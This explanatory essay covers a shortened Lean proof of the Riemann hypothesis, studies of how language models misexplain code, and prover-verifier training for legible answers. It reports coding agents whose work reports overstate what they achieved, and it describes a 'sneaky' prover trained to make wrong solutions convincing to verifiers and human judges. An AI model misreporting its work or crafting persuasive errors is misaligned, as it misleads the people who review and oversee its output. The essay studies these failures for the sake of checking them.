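The usual comparison, from 17 million lines to 76,000, slightly overstates the reduction because the first figure includes blank lines and the second doesn't. The compact edition is 154 times shorter if you count every line and about 204 times shorter if you count only code.

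Sernau said little about the method, but Jay quotes the main idea. Sernau expanded the definitions to get one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications in it, and then folded the result into definitions again. This allowed simplifications across the boundaries between the old files.

The same procedure works on `long_way`. The last line, `swapped.2`, looks irreducible until you replace `swapped` with its definition, which gives `⟨h.2, h.1⟩.2`. The `.2` takes the second half of the pair, so the expression reduces to `h.1`, which is the short proof. In the original proof, the two halves of a detour like this could be in different files, and neither file would look wasteful.

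Expanding and refolding wasn't enough for some parts of the proof, which needed completely new arguments. One example was removing the material related to Vandiver's conjecture, a statement in algebraic number theory. This goes beyond what people usually call refactoring, but it is allowed here because the contract covers only the theorems, much as a sorting algorithm can be replaced with another that gives the same results.

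Takamatsu and colleagues measured how thorough the rewrite was by comparing the Lean community's main version, which is based on the readable edition, with the volunteers' version. Only 47 of the main version's 26,018 declarations matched one in the volunteers' version, either by name and statement or by a distinctive enough statement alone. Nine of those 47 were the fixed theorems and definitions that the task required. The comparison matched text, so some old lemmas may remain in different words.

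The proof got shorter because it had about a thirtieth as many declarations. Their average length stayed at about 13.5 lines, so the reduction did not come from making each one denser, which is encouraging for readers. References to outside libraries fell roughly in proportion, so the rewrite did not simply move work into Mathlib.

However, a reader who had studied part of the original would find almost none of it in the new version and would have to start again. Shortening the proof only by deletion would avoid this, because the remaining text would stay the same.

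### Checking the short version

By November 26, Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* had reported a full check of the compact edition. All 794 modules compiled, and the five theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. A comparison tool confirmed that the theorems matched the required statements exactly, and six kernels accepted the proof. The comparison took five hours. It ran without the usual sandbox, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer, but Andrew Sutherland of MIT got the same result with one.

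Molnár then repeated the full check, including the sandbox, on a single workstation, using eight of its 20 processor cores. Building the proof took 49 minutes and the check took under four hours, whereas Schiller needed 52 hours just to compile the original. The machines differed, but the gap is large enough to matter, because many more people can repeat a check that runs overnight on one computer.

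The file of statements is byte-for-byte identical in both releases, but the releases use different versions of Mathlib, which supplies the definitions the statements rely on. Identical text therefore doesn't guarantee identical meaning. Artificial Wasteland reports that Sutherland found the top-level definitions unchanged and some lower-level ones different, and had not formally checked that the two versions are equivalent. This is very unlikely to affect the result, because each version of the theorem is a reasonable statement of the hypothesis in its own right.

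### How much of the difficulty was accidental

The compact edition has about 99.4% fewer lines than the original. If lines measured difficulty, at least that share of the original's difficulty would have been accidental. Brooks doubted that the share was as high as nine-tenths for ordinary software.

Line count is only a rough measure of how long a proof takes to read, but it matters at this scale. At five seconds a line and eight hours a day, reading the original would take over eight years, while the compact edition would take about 20 days. Understanding the number theory would take much longer in both cases, but a determined specialist might be able to finish the compact edition, which no person could do with the original.

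The readable edition suggests that shortening a proof stops helping readers at some point. The same people, working with the same model, used about four times as much code when they were writing for readers. The count of 300,000 lines excludes comments, so they don't explain the difference. Nobody has reported testing the two editions on readers, so the only evidence is that their makers thought the longer one was easier to follow. That seems plausible, because named intermediate results and separate steps take up space, and removing them is one of the easiest ways to shorten a proof.

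The readable edition is also better organized. Takamatsu and colleagues found that the community's version of the readable edition has a general library that doesn't depend on the parts specific to this proof. In the volunteers' version of the original, the main divisions all depended on one another, so there was no natural place to start reading.

It is harder to say how much of what remains is essential. The shortest known proof only sets an upper limit, and a shorter one may soon lower that limit. Jay quotes a developer who was about 70% of the way through a separate rewrite, at 35,000 lines, when Sernau's appeared. At that rate, the finished rewrite would have been about 50,000 lines, though the last 30% could easily have been the hardest.

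Some of the length also comes from gaps in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library. According to Jay's account of the rh-trim project, the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the original proof, and the rest builds tools for it, including established mathematics that Mathlib didn't yet have. A mathematician writing for other mathematicians would cite that work. Whether it adds to the proof's difficulty depends on what the reader already knows.

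### Explaining the proof to mathematicians

Mathematicians have also tried to explain the proof in ordinary mathematical language. A rewritten Lean proof doesn't compile if it omits a necessary step, but the kernel can't check these explanations, so readers may not notice when a step is missing.

Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. It covers only the zeta function, and derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, together with two estimates for Dirichlet characters. The guide proves the two estimates from published theorems, but only reduces the inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses. It proves none of these outright, and lists what remains to be written. The gaps are unsurprising, since the draft is dated November 22, two days after the release. Stating them openly makes the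 guide much more useful, because readers know which parts still rest on the Lean proof.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) instead divides the argument into 14 components, links each step to the Lean source, and marks which deductions the kernel has checked separately. A reader who doubts a sentence can look up the code behind it, which makes mistakes easier to find. The sentence can still describe the code incorrectly, as can an explanation of any program.

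*On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) is the most complete written version, at about 700 pages. It follows the structure of Sernau's readable edition but relies on published mathematics instead of the Lean code. Its central result limits how far a weighted sum over primes up to x can rise above its expected value. The limit is roughly x^(−1/2 + δ), for any small positive δ, and a zero to the right of the critical line would contradict it. Liu derives the limit by comparing upper and lower bounds on the size of a determinant, using different areas of number theory for each bound.

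Those 700 pages give a better idea of the essential difficulty than any count of Lean lines, because they leave out what specialists can look up. But they are harder to trust than the code. Codex and Claude helped with the reasoning as well as the drafting. Liu thanks a colleague for pointing out an error, and finding any others will take careful reading.

No mathematician seems to have read the Lean proof from beginning to end yet, although people have been certain since the day after its release that the theorem is true. Takamatsu and colleagues quote the documentation of Sernau's editions, "No mathematician has read it through", and add that nobody has read all of the original. Fukui wrote in late November that AI agents had read the compact edition unit by unit, but that no human had reviewed the result. Acceptance by mathematicians who had read and absorbed the argument had "not yet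 happened". No full reading appears to have been reported by early December.

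## How explanations of code go wrong, and how to test them

A team that doesn't want to replace opaque code can ask a model to explain it. The model can work out what the instructions do, but it can also draw on names, comments, messages for users, and the code's resemblance to programs it saw in training. These clues are usually right, which is why human programmers rely on them too. But they mostly reflect what somebody meant the code to do, so a model that relies on them will describe the intended behavior even where the code does something else.

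One explanation of the original power-of-two function, `return x and not (x & (x - 1))`, is "Tests for a power of two". This is true, at least if callers use the result only as a condition. Another explanation, "Tests whether Python's printed binary form of x has exactly one 1", sounds more precise and is correct for zero and every positive integer, but it is wrong for −8, as was the faulty rewrite that counted the 1s in `bin(x)`.

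A reviewer who believed the second explanation would have a reason to approve that rewrite. Extra detail makes an explanation more useful for checking code but also gives the model more chances to be wrong.

### Describing the purpose instead of the behavior

Khatib, Vasilescu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code*, measured how often models miss what code does. They asked a model to explain a program in plain English, made a small change that altered the program's behavior (a mutation), and asked again in a fresh session. The model succeeded if a person comparing the two explanations could tell what had changed.

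One program contained a heap, a list arranged so that the smallest item always comes first. Its `get_min` function returned `self.heap[0]`, the first item. The researchers changed this to `self.heap[-1]`, the last item, which usually isn't the smallest. GPT-4 explained both versions with the same sentence: "This method returns the smallest element in the heap."

The study made 624 such comparisons on 62 programs:

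| Programs | Model | Comparisons | Change visible in the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 written with GPT-4 and edited by hand | GPT-4 | 324 | 38.9% |
| 50 written by people | GPT-4 | 150 | 49.3% |
| The same 50 | GPT-5.2 | 150 | 85.3% |

The first set had three programs at each of four levels of complexity. GPT-4's success rate was 76.5% for single functions, 33.3% for single classes, 28.4% for programs with several classes, and 17.3% for programs that also ran several threads. The median program was 60 lines long where GPT-4 succeeded and 116 lines where it failed. The position of the change within the program made no clear difference.

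The kind of change had no significant effect in the first set either. On the programs written by people, which each received one change of each kind, the results were:

| Kind of change | GPT-4 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing, repeating or moving a statement | 46% | 76% |
| Changing an operator, such as `==` to `!=` | 44% | 88% |
| Changing a constant or parameter | 58% | 92% |

More than half of GPT-5.2's 22 failures involved changed statements. A missing line is harder to notice than a wrong constant, because the constant is visible on the page.

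Some failures were false explanations. When the researchers removed the line `j += 1` from a merge sort, GPT-4 still described the index as increasing, as it does in a normal merge sort. In another program, they made a function print customers' shopping carts instead of their wallet balances, but left the label "Wallet: " in place. GPT-4 still described the function as printing balances.

Other explanations were too vague to reveal the change. One function found the root of a group of items and returned it. The researchers changed `return i` to a bare `return`, so the function returned nothing, but GPT-4 didn't mention the return value when explaining either version. Khatib and colleagues count vague and false explanations together as failures, so GPT-5.2's rate of false explanations may be lower than its 14.7% failure rate.

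In more than 48% of its successes, GPT-5.2 also identified the change as an error, with phrases such as "will crash" or "should be". That helps a reviewer, but it suggests that the model may be comparing the code with a standard algorithm. This works well for merge sort but would work less well for a company's billing rules, which have no standard version.

The GPT-5.2 result is also a best case, because most of the 50 programs are single functions and nobody tested that model on the more complex set. But OpenAI has since released stronger models, and a more demanding prompt than "explain this in plain English" might produce more detail.

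Evidence also suggests that newer models describe their own code more accurately. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examined programs that models wrote to predict risks, such as the risk to a child if an agency decides not to investigate a report. Some models described their programs as estimating this risk, but the code also trained the predictor on cases that the agency had investigated. When the prompts gave context about the problem, such misleading descriptions appeared in 8.1% of responses from the first set of models (131 of 1,619) and 0.15% of responses from a set of frontier models (2 of 1,350).

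### Misleading names and comments

*When Names Disappear* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models depend on names in code by replacing the names without changing what the code did. With the original names, GPT-4o recognized one class as a game of Minesweeper. Without them, it described grid updates and neighbor counts line by line and never mentioned a game.

The researchers had GPT-4o score explanations from four models against reference explanations, on a scale from 0 to 100:

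| Model | Ordinary classes, before and after renaming | Contest solutions, before and after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.3 → 58.7 | 73.4 → 70.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 83.6 → 78.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.2 → 66.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 |

Renaming mattered much less for programming contest solutions, which tend to use one- or two-letter names anyway. The purpose of such a program is often clear from its algorithm alone.

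An explanation can score lower without being false. Every sentence about the grid and its neighbors could be true, and the explanation would still score badly for not identifying the game. For opaque code, such omissions may be more common than false statements. If the names are uninformative, a model may describe each line accurately but leave out the code's purpose, which the reviewer needed most.

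Le and colleagues also asked models to predict what programs would output. Output doesn't depend on names, but accuracy still fell in most cases when the names were changed. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the classes fell from 90.0% to 69.3% when the new names looked almost identical to one another, but only to 88.8% when they were misleading, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds. Some of the drop in accuracy therefore probably came from mixing names up rather than from losing their meaning.

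Llama 4 Maverick also sometimes answered from memory. When given contest programs with new inputs, it gave the output for the old input in nine cases, but in only three when the names in the code were misleading. This suggests that familiar names can prompt a memorized answer.

Replacing names with random ones can even prevent some errors. *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026) tested whether models could recognize particular algorithms in code. With random names, the share of real examples they found fell by 4 to 5 percentage points, but a larger share of the examples they reported were correct. One possible reason is that they no longer reported a sorting algorithm just because a method was named `sort`.

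Misleading comments reduce models' accuracy more than uninformative names do. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 17 models predicted the output of programs. When the models answered directly, adding comments that contradicted the code lowered accuracy by an average of 13.5 percentage points, compared with 4.6 points for replacing names with neutral ones. False messages in `print` statements lowered accuracy about as much as false comments.

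False comments reduced models' accuracy by an average of 24% of its original value, but by only 15% when the models reasoned step by step. Telling models to ignore the comments was less reliable. On the harder programs, DeepSeek-V3 with step-by-step reasoning scored 92.1% without false comments and 70.2% with them. Telling it to ignore the comments raised its score only to 82.1%. It is safer to delete the comments before asking for an explanation, then check them separately against the code.

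Models trained to reason at length were generally, but not always, harder to mislead. When Lam and colleagues added plausible but wrong hints about a program's result, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini on the harder programs fell by 28 points at its highest effort setting, while DeepSeek-R1's fell by less than one point.

These models are now old, but a newer one has shown a related weakness. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 corrected wrong names in readable code but kept them when it restored obfuscated code. In 15 of 17 runs on one program, it kept the wrong names but also described the operation correctly in comments, so the two contradicted each other. The experiments covered only two programs, and their designer also judged the comments. Still, such a contradiction is a reason for a reviewer to trace the code.

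### What the false claims are about

Bae, Na and colleagues (2026), in *ReFEree*, had three people look for factual errors in 300 explanations of Python and Java functions, written by GPT-4, CodeLlama and Qwen-Coder. They sorted the errors into four main classes, which the table illustrates with a function that converts web addresses containing non-English characters:

| Class of error | Share | Example |
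|---|---|---|
| Wrong functionality | 35% | "Converts every address", when it leaves plain English ones alone |
| Irrelevant context | 33% | "Particularly useful in web crawlers", when nothing in the code supports this |
| Wrong type | 15% | "Returns a list", when it returns text |
| Wrong name | 14% | "Uses `urlparse`", when it uses `urlsplit` |

The remaining 3% were minor problems such as repetition. Wrong functionality often came from misunderstanding other functions that the code called.

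Claims in the second class, about why code exists, are often what a reader most wants, but the reader can rarely confirm them from the code alone. A claim about web crawlers might be invented, or it might be correct and confirmed by the project's documentation. A model should therefore give its source for any claim about purpose.

An agent that rewrites code usually also writes a report on what it did, and many developers read only the report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 such reports from real projects and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. It also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved.

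About a fifth of the 339 claims described behavior that didn't occur under some condition. In one case, the agent reported that a function filtered out work sessions belonging to a project's main branch. The agent had added a filter, and the tests passed. But under one condition, an earlier `return` skipped the step that listed the sessions to exclude, so the filter did nothing. A reader who looked only at the new filter would have found the claim convincing.

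### Comparing each claim with the code

The most direct test of an explanation is to split it into claims and compare each one with the code. ReFEree, the method that Bae and colleagues built, automates this. It gives a model one sentence at a time, together with the code and any functions, classes or variables that the code directly depends on, and asks whether the sentence contains each of the four kinds of error. The score is

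score = answers with no error found ÷ (4 × number of sentences).

To test the method, the researchers had people rate the accuracy of explanations of 2,055 functions. The average correlation between ReFEree's scores and these ratings was 0.46 for Python and 0.48 for Java, compared with 0.40 and 0.41 for the best earlier method. Without the related code, the Python correlation fell to 0.40, so nearly all of the improvement for Python came from looking up what the function depended on. On individual sentences, ReFEree agreed with people about 93% of the time.

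Older measures that count the words an explanation shares with a reference text had almost no correlation with the Python ratings. *Toward Interactive Understanding of Code APIs* (Ashok, Thomason and May, 2026) illustrates why with "True if arg0 is even" and "True if arg0 is odd", which share almost every word but mean opposite things.

ReFEree's overall score can still be high when an explanation contains a serious error. If one sentence in a ten-sentence explanation contains one kind of error, the score is 39/40, or 97.5%, even if that sentence would lead a programmer to delete customer data. The list of flagged sentences is much more useful to a reviewer than the overall score. The test was also somewhat artificial, because the researchers had ChatGPT put errors into the explanations.

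Yang and colleagues tested a similar method on errors that arose naturally. Their detector gave GPT-6 Astra a list of common error types and had it compare each claim in an agent's report with the record of the agent's work. It caught 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. When the same model was simply asked to find unfaithful claims, those figures were 59.7% and 78.8%. For example, it then missed a claim that a list had "infinite scroll", when the code loaded more items only after the user pressed a button. A systematic check of each claim is therefore worth asking for, even with a current model.

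Asking a model for a single overall grade is less reliable. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4-turbo was the best of the judges tested. Even so, it accepted half of the wrong programs and agreed only moderately with people about the quality of explanations. In *TREAT* (2025), a GPT-4o judge gave GPT-5's explanations 98.4% and the human baseline 44.6%. The newer GPT-5.2 scored only 85.3% in the mutation study, so the high grade may mostly reflect how thorough and well written GPT-5's explanations seemed.

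Comparing an explanation's claims with the code doesn't reveal what the explanation leaves out. For example, "Adds up payments by customer" would pass this check for the earlier payments function, although it doesn't mention that the function ignores negative amounts. Rubinstein's guide to the Riemann proof partly avoids this problem by listing its own gaps, but an author can list only the gaps they know about.

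### Changing the code under an explanation

The mutation study tested how well models explain code in general, but a reviewer can use the same idea to find gaps in a single explanation. The reviewer changes what the code does and checks whether the explanation is still true. If it is, the explanation doesn't cover the behavior that changed.

In the payments function, for example, a reviewer could delete the condition `if t[1] > 0`. Refunds, recorded as negative amounts, would then reduce a customer's total. The explanation "Adds up payments by customer" fits both versions, so anyone who needs to know how the function handles refunds needs a better one, such as "Adds up each customer's positive payments", which fits only the original.

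Changing the code and checking whether the explanation still fits finds omissions that a comparison of claims would miss, but only in the places somebody thinks to change. Khatib and colleagues had people do the checking. Two of them independently classified the first 324 cases and agreed on 96.6%, so the judgment isn't especially hard, but it is slow. A model could do it faster, but it might make the same mistake as the model that wrote the explanation and assume the changed code implements the usual algorithm.

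Some gaps in an explanation don't matter. An explanation that covered every possible change would have to describe everything the code does, and few people would want to read it. The reviewer still has to decide which differences affect the code's contract.

### Rebuilding the code from its explanation

Someone who has never seen the code should be able to write an equivalent program from a complete and correct explanation. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin, 2024) turns this into an automatic test. A model describes a piece of code, the researchers remove the code, and the model writes it again from the description. The round trip succeeds if the new code passes the original's tests.

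Sometimes a model can guess the missing code from its surroundings, so the researchers also replaced the description with an empty note, "TODO: Implement." They call the difference the lift:

lift = success rate with the description − success rate with the empty note.

On the HumanEval exercises, DeepSeekCoder-33B succeeded in 40.2% of round trips, compared with about 10% without a description, a lift of 30.4 points. The weakest model, PaLM 2-S, had a lift of −0.2 points, so its descriptions did not help.

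A failed round trip doesn't show that the explanation was wrong, because the second model may have written bad code. Ashok and colleagues had a coding model rebuild Python functions from reference descriptions, which were supposed to be correct. On average, the rebuilt functions gave the right output for only 73% of the test inputs. GPT-4o did no better. Khatib and colleagues decided against using round trips in their study because errors in the rebuilt code could have hidden whether an explanation had captured a small change.

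A good explanation can also fail because it leaves out details on purpose. *Round-Trip Mutation Testing* (2026) uses such omissions to evaluate a project's tests. It has a model describe a function's general goal without implementation details, then has a model rewrite the function from that description. The new version often behaves a little differently, so it can be used to check whether the tests would detect the difference.

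Passing is also weak evidence that an explanation helps a reader. The table shows what would probably happen to three explanations of the original power-of-two function:

| Explanation | Round trip | Use to a reader |
|---|---|---|
| "Return x and not (x & (x - 1))" | Passes on every input | None, because it only repeats the code |
| "Tests for a power of two" | May fail if the tests require the number 0 for input 0 | Gives the purpose |
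| "Tests whether Python's printed binary form has exactly one 1" | May pass if the tests leave out −1, −2, −4 and so on | Misleading for negative numbers |

The useless explanation scores highest. Allamanis and colleagues acknowledge that a model could get a perfect score by reciting the code, and that training on this score could teach it to do so. They limited descriptions to 128 characters to force models to summarize. That works for ordinary code, but the first explanation in the table is only 30 characters long, well within the limit. Dense code may have no exact description shorter than the code itself, so a length limit does little to prevent recitation of the code that most needs explaining.

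The false explanation might pass even if the tests include −8. The second model could recognize the task and write the usual bit trick instead of following the explanation, which would correct the error without anyone noticing. Using a different model for the second step doesn't necessarily prevent this, since most models can produce the trick.

*Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (2026) uses a stricter test in which the model must recover the original exactly, not just something equivalent. Exact recovery is easier to score, but it would favor the recited line in the table even more strongly. Asking models to reflect on their failures and try again brought little improvement after the first revision.

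### Turning claims into checks a machine can run

Some claims can become code. The claim about the printed binary form is equivalent to saying that this function always returns True, where `f` is the original power-of-two function:

```python
def claim_holds(x):
    return bool(f(x)) == (bin(x).count("1") == 1)
```

The code returns True for 8, 6 and 0, but False for −8, which disproves the claim. Once a claim is in this form, a team can test it with fuzzing or try to prove it with a solver, instead of relying on a model's opinion of the sentence.

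A claim about a whole function usually has two parts. A precondition describes the inputs that the function accepts, and a postcondition describes what must be true when it finishes. A function with a loop may also need an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every round. Together, these are called annotations. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the annotations for a function that returns the largest number in a list can look like this:

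```
requires numbers.Length >= 1
ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < numbers.Length ==> largest >= numbers[i]
ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < numbers.Length && largest == numbers[i]
```

The first line requires a list with at least one number. The second specifies that no number in the list is greater than the result, `largest`, and the third that `largest` is in the list. The verifier will reject the code if either of these last two conditions fails for any such list.

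Suppose a model writes only the first two lines. Both are correct, and the verifier accepts them, but true annotations can leave out something important, just as true sentences can. Here, a function that returned the largest number plus one would also satisfy them. A reviewer who sees the word "verified" might assume that a machine had checked the function's whole purpose.

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng et al., 2023) presents a set of checks designed to catch this. The system takes the code, its annotations and a description in ordinary language. The verifier first checks that the code satisfies the annotations. GPT-4 then tries to reconstruct the code from the annotations alone. It also tries to reconstruct the code and the annotations from the description, and the description from the code and from the annotations. The system accepts the program only if every reconstruction matches the original.

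Rebuilding the code from the annotations is meant to catch the missing third line. Without that line, GPT-4 has no explicit instruction to return a number from the list. The system also hides the function's name during this step, since `maxArray` would reveal what the function does. GPT-4 might still guess this from the two remaining lines, and the incomplete annotations would then pass.

Clover accepted 87% of the correct programs in a set of textbook-level examples and none of the incorrect ones the researchers had planted. It also found six incorrect programs in a separate collection written by people. These are encouraging results for GPT-4, which is much weaker than today's models. But only some of the checks are exact. Dafny can prove that code satisfies its annotations, or that two sets of annotations are equivalent, but GPT-4 judged whether two descriptions in ordinary language meant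 the same thing.

The translation from a sentence into an annotation is therefore the weak point. If a model misreads the sentence, the verifier may prove something that nobody claimed. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a clause-by-clause check that every part of the sentence has a counterpart in the formal version, and vice versa. The paper also discusses Claimcheck, which translates proved statements back into ordinary language so that they can be compared with the intended claim. Such round trips, according to the paper, don't always reliably show that a translation is correct.

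In the largest-number example, a clause-by-clause check should catch the missing line if the sentence is "returns the largest number in the list", because "in the list" would have no counterpart. The check wouldn't help if the sentence left out "in the list" too. It also can't do much with a claim such as "the limit is 4 because the old hardware had four channels". A machine can check that the limit is 4, but the reason has to come from the hardware manual or somebody who remembers it.

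## Training models to give checkable answers

Rewriting and explaining both start with output that is already hard to read. The alternative is to train a model to give more legible answers, meaning that a less capable checker can more reliably tell whether they are correct by reading them. During training the checker is usually a small model, because people couldn't supply enough judgments. Researchers hope that answers a small model can check will also be easier for people to check.

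In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran their main experiments on grade-school mathematics, where a program can grade an answer by comparing it with a known number. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family with a reward only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. This supports the suspicion that rewarding only results produces output that people can't follow, but it is indirect evidence about code because the solutions were mathematical prose.

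### The prover–verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues then tried a game adapted from a 2021 proposal by Anil and others. A large model, the prover, writes a solution, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely it is to be correct. The prover's instructions randomly assign it a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles it should write a solution that the verifier accepts, but the solution should be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky one.

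OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so the father is 45. After one round of training, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36, an error that is easy to spot. After three rounds, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and the father 75. The arithmetic in that version is right, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

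Each round has two phases, which use separate halves of the problems:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using a balanced mixture from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns, by reinforcement learning, to get higher scores from that verifier in whichever role it has.

The second phase can stop when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Those wrong solutions then go into the verifier's next training set, so the same trick is less likely to work again. Both models restart from their original state each round, and only the collected solutions carry over.

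The game has two goals, completeness and soundness. Completeness means the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts all of its solutions. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write. Real models can only approximate these properties, and researchers cannot test every possible sneaky prover.

The details of the reward mattered a lot. The obvious design gives a fixed penalty to any solution whose correctness doesn't fit the role, and otherwise gives the verifier's score. With this reward, the two roles soon developed different styles, so a verifier could do well by recognizing the style without learning to find mistakes. A reward that gave −1 to every solution with a below-average score, whatever its role, worked better. It made convincing the verifier a higher priority than being right or wrong.

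The verifier's size also mattered. Training went well when the verifier's initial training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computation as the prover's. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions filled with repeated phrases. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues note that better settings might have fixed both problems.

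### The test with human judges

To find out whether people benefited too, Kirchner and colleagues asked 75 paid judges to decide whether solutions were correct. The judges had 45 seconds per solution and couldn't use a calculator or scratch paper. They saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the untrained prover, from the model trained only for correctness, and from the helpful prover after each round. Nobody told them whether their judgments were right. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four judges who did no better than chance.

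The judges were slower and less accurate on solutions from the model trained only for correctness. According to OpenAI, they made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimized solutions. The judges became faster and more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds. By the end, its solutions were about as easy to judge as the untrained prover's, and many more of them were correct.

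The test's strict time limit makes it relevant to opaque code, because code reviewers also have limited time to follow what they read. But solutions to grade-school problems are short and follow a standard pattern, so the result may not apply to a program with many interacting parts. The test also left out problems on which a prover's samples were all correct or all incorrect, which were about a third of the problems in each round.

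The evidence about the sneaky prover is weaker. In a pilot with ten judges and a one-minute limit, people caught fewer of its errors in later rounds. The judges saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue may explain some of the decline. If the prover's training also contributed, the method produces a model that is good at misleading people. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using this model to produce flawed examples for training models that criticize solutions.

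The helpful prover, which was trained to write checkable solutions, solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only for correctness. This loss in accuracy is called the legibility tax. OpenAI describes the same result as keeping half of the improvement from training only for correctness.

One likely cause is that the prover used the same text both to work out the answer, which may call for false starts and shortcuts, and to convince a small verifier. Kirchner and colleagues proposed having a separate model do the second task by rewriting a finished but illegible solution as a readable one.

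### Separating the solver from the translator

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) trained a solver only to get correct answers and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, reads the solver's work and rewrites it. This is the same arrangement as asking a model to make working code readable after somebody else has written it.

The translator has two roles. In the faithful role, it should write a convincing solution with the same final answer as the solver's, whether that answer is right or wrong. In the sneaky role, it is given the correct answer and should write a convincing solution with a different one. The verifier's task is still to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

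Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness to require the verifier to accept the translator's solution only when the answer is correct. A system can therefore be fully checkable and still make mistakes, as long as the verifier rejects them.

For each problem, let F be the faithful translation, S the sneaky one, and v the verifier's score from 0 to 1. The two rewards are averages over all problems:

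verifier's reward = −½ × [loss(v(F), correct(F)) + loss(v(S), correct(S))]

translator's reward = ½ × [r(v(F), faithful(F)) + r(v(S), incorrect(S))]

Here correct(F) is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it isn't, and faithful(F) is 1 if the answer matches the solver's. The loss is zero only when the score equals the true label. The function r must always give a higher reward to a translation whose answer fits its role than to one whose answer doesn't. Among translations whose answers fit, it must give a higher reward to those the verifier scores higher.

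One function that follows both rules sets the translator's reward to the verifier's score if the answer fits the translator's role, and to −1 otherwise. Suppose the correct answer is 168 and the solver found it, but a sneaky translation answers 126. The verifier scores the faithful translation 0.9 and the sneaky one 0.3. The translator's reward is ½ × (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.6. If the loss is the squared error, the verifier's reward is −½ × (0.01 + 0.09) = −0.05. The verifier would do better by moving its scores toward 1 for the faithful translation and 0 for the sneaky one, while the sneaky translator would do better by making a translation with a wrong answer more convincing.

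### What the theorem guarantees

Kim and Lee consider a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the translator then gives its best response in both roles. They prove that the game is at equilibrium, meaning neither side can improve, exactly when the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound.

One half of the proof assumes those three properties and shows that no player can gain by changing its strategy. The verifier's labels are all correct, so its loss is already zero. The faithful translator gets the maximum score when the solver is right. When the solver is wrong, the translator has to repeat a wrong answer, and soundness means no wrong answer can score above zero. For the same reason, the sneaky translator can't raise its score.

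The other half starts from an equilibrium. A verifier that labels everything correctly would have zero loss, and the verifier chooses first, so at equilibrium its loss must be zero. Each property then follows, because a failure would lead to a contradiction:

- If a translation weren't faithful, the translator could earn more by switching to the solver's answer.
- If the verifier gave a correct translation less than full marks, its loss wouldn't be zero.
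- If some wrong solution could score above zero, the sneaky translator would use one that does, and again the verifier's loss wouldn't be zero.

The theorem does not guarantee that the translator will show useful reasoning. It puts no limit on the verifier's ability, so the verifier could know every answer and ignore the reasoning. A translator that wrote only "Answer: 168" would then be faithful, and the verifier would be complete and sound. Any pressure to show useful reasoning has to come from the experiment's use of a verifier that is too weak to solve the problems itself.

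The reward in the experiment also differed from the one in the theorem. The translator wrote four versions for each problem and role, and the verifier's scores for the four were rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A version earned −2 if its answer didn't fit the role or its score was no better than average. Otherwise it earned its rescaled score, except that the faithful translator earned *minus* that score when the solver was wrong. Without the minus sign, the faithful translator would have learned to make the solver's mistakes convincing.

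### Results on grade-school mathematics

Kim and Lee used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters as the solver and translator, and Qwen2 with 1.5 billion as the verifier. After eight rounds, they measured accuracy on 1,024 new problems:

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Translator's versions of the solver's answers | 56.9% |
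| Kim and Lee's version of the older game | 22.3% |

The translator's answer matched the solver's on 99.8% of the problems, so translation barely reduced accuracy. The difference between 57.0% and 56.9% is a single problem.

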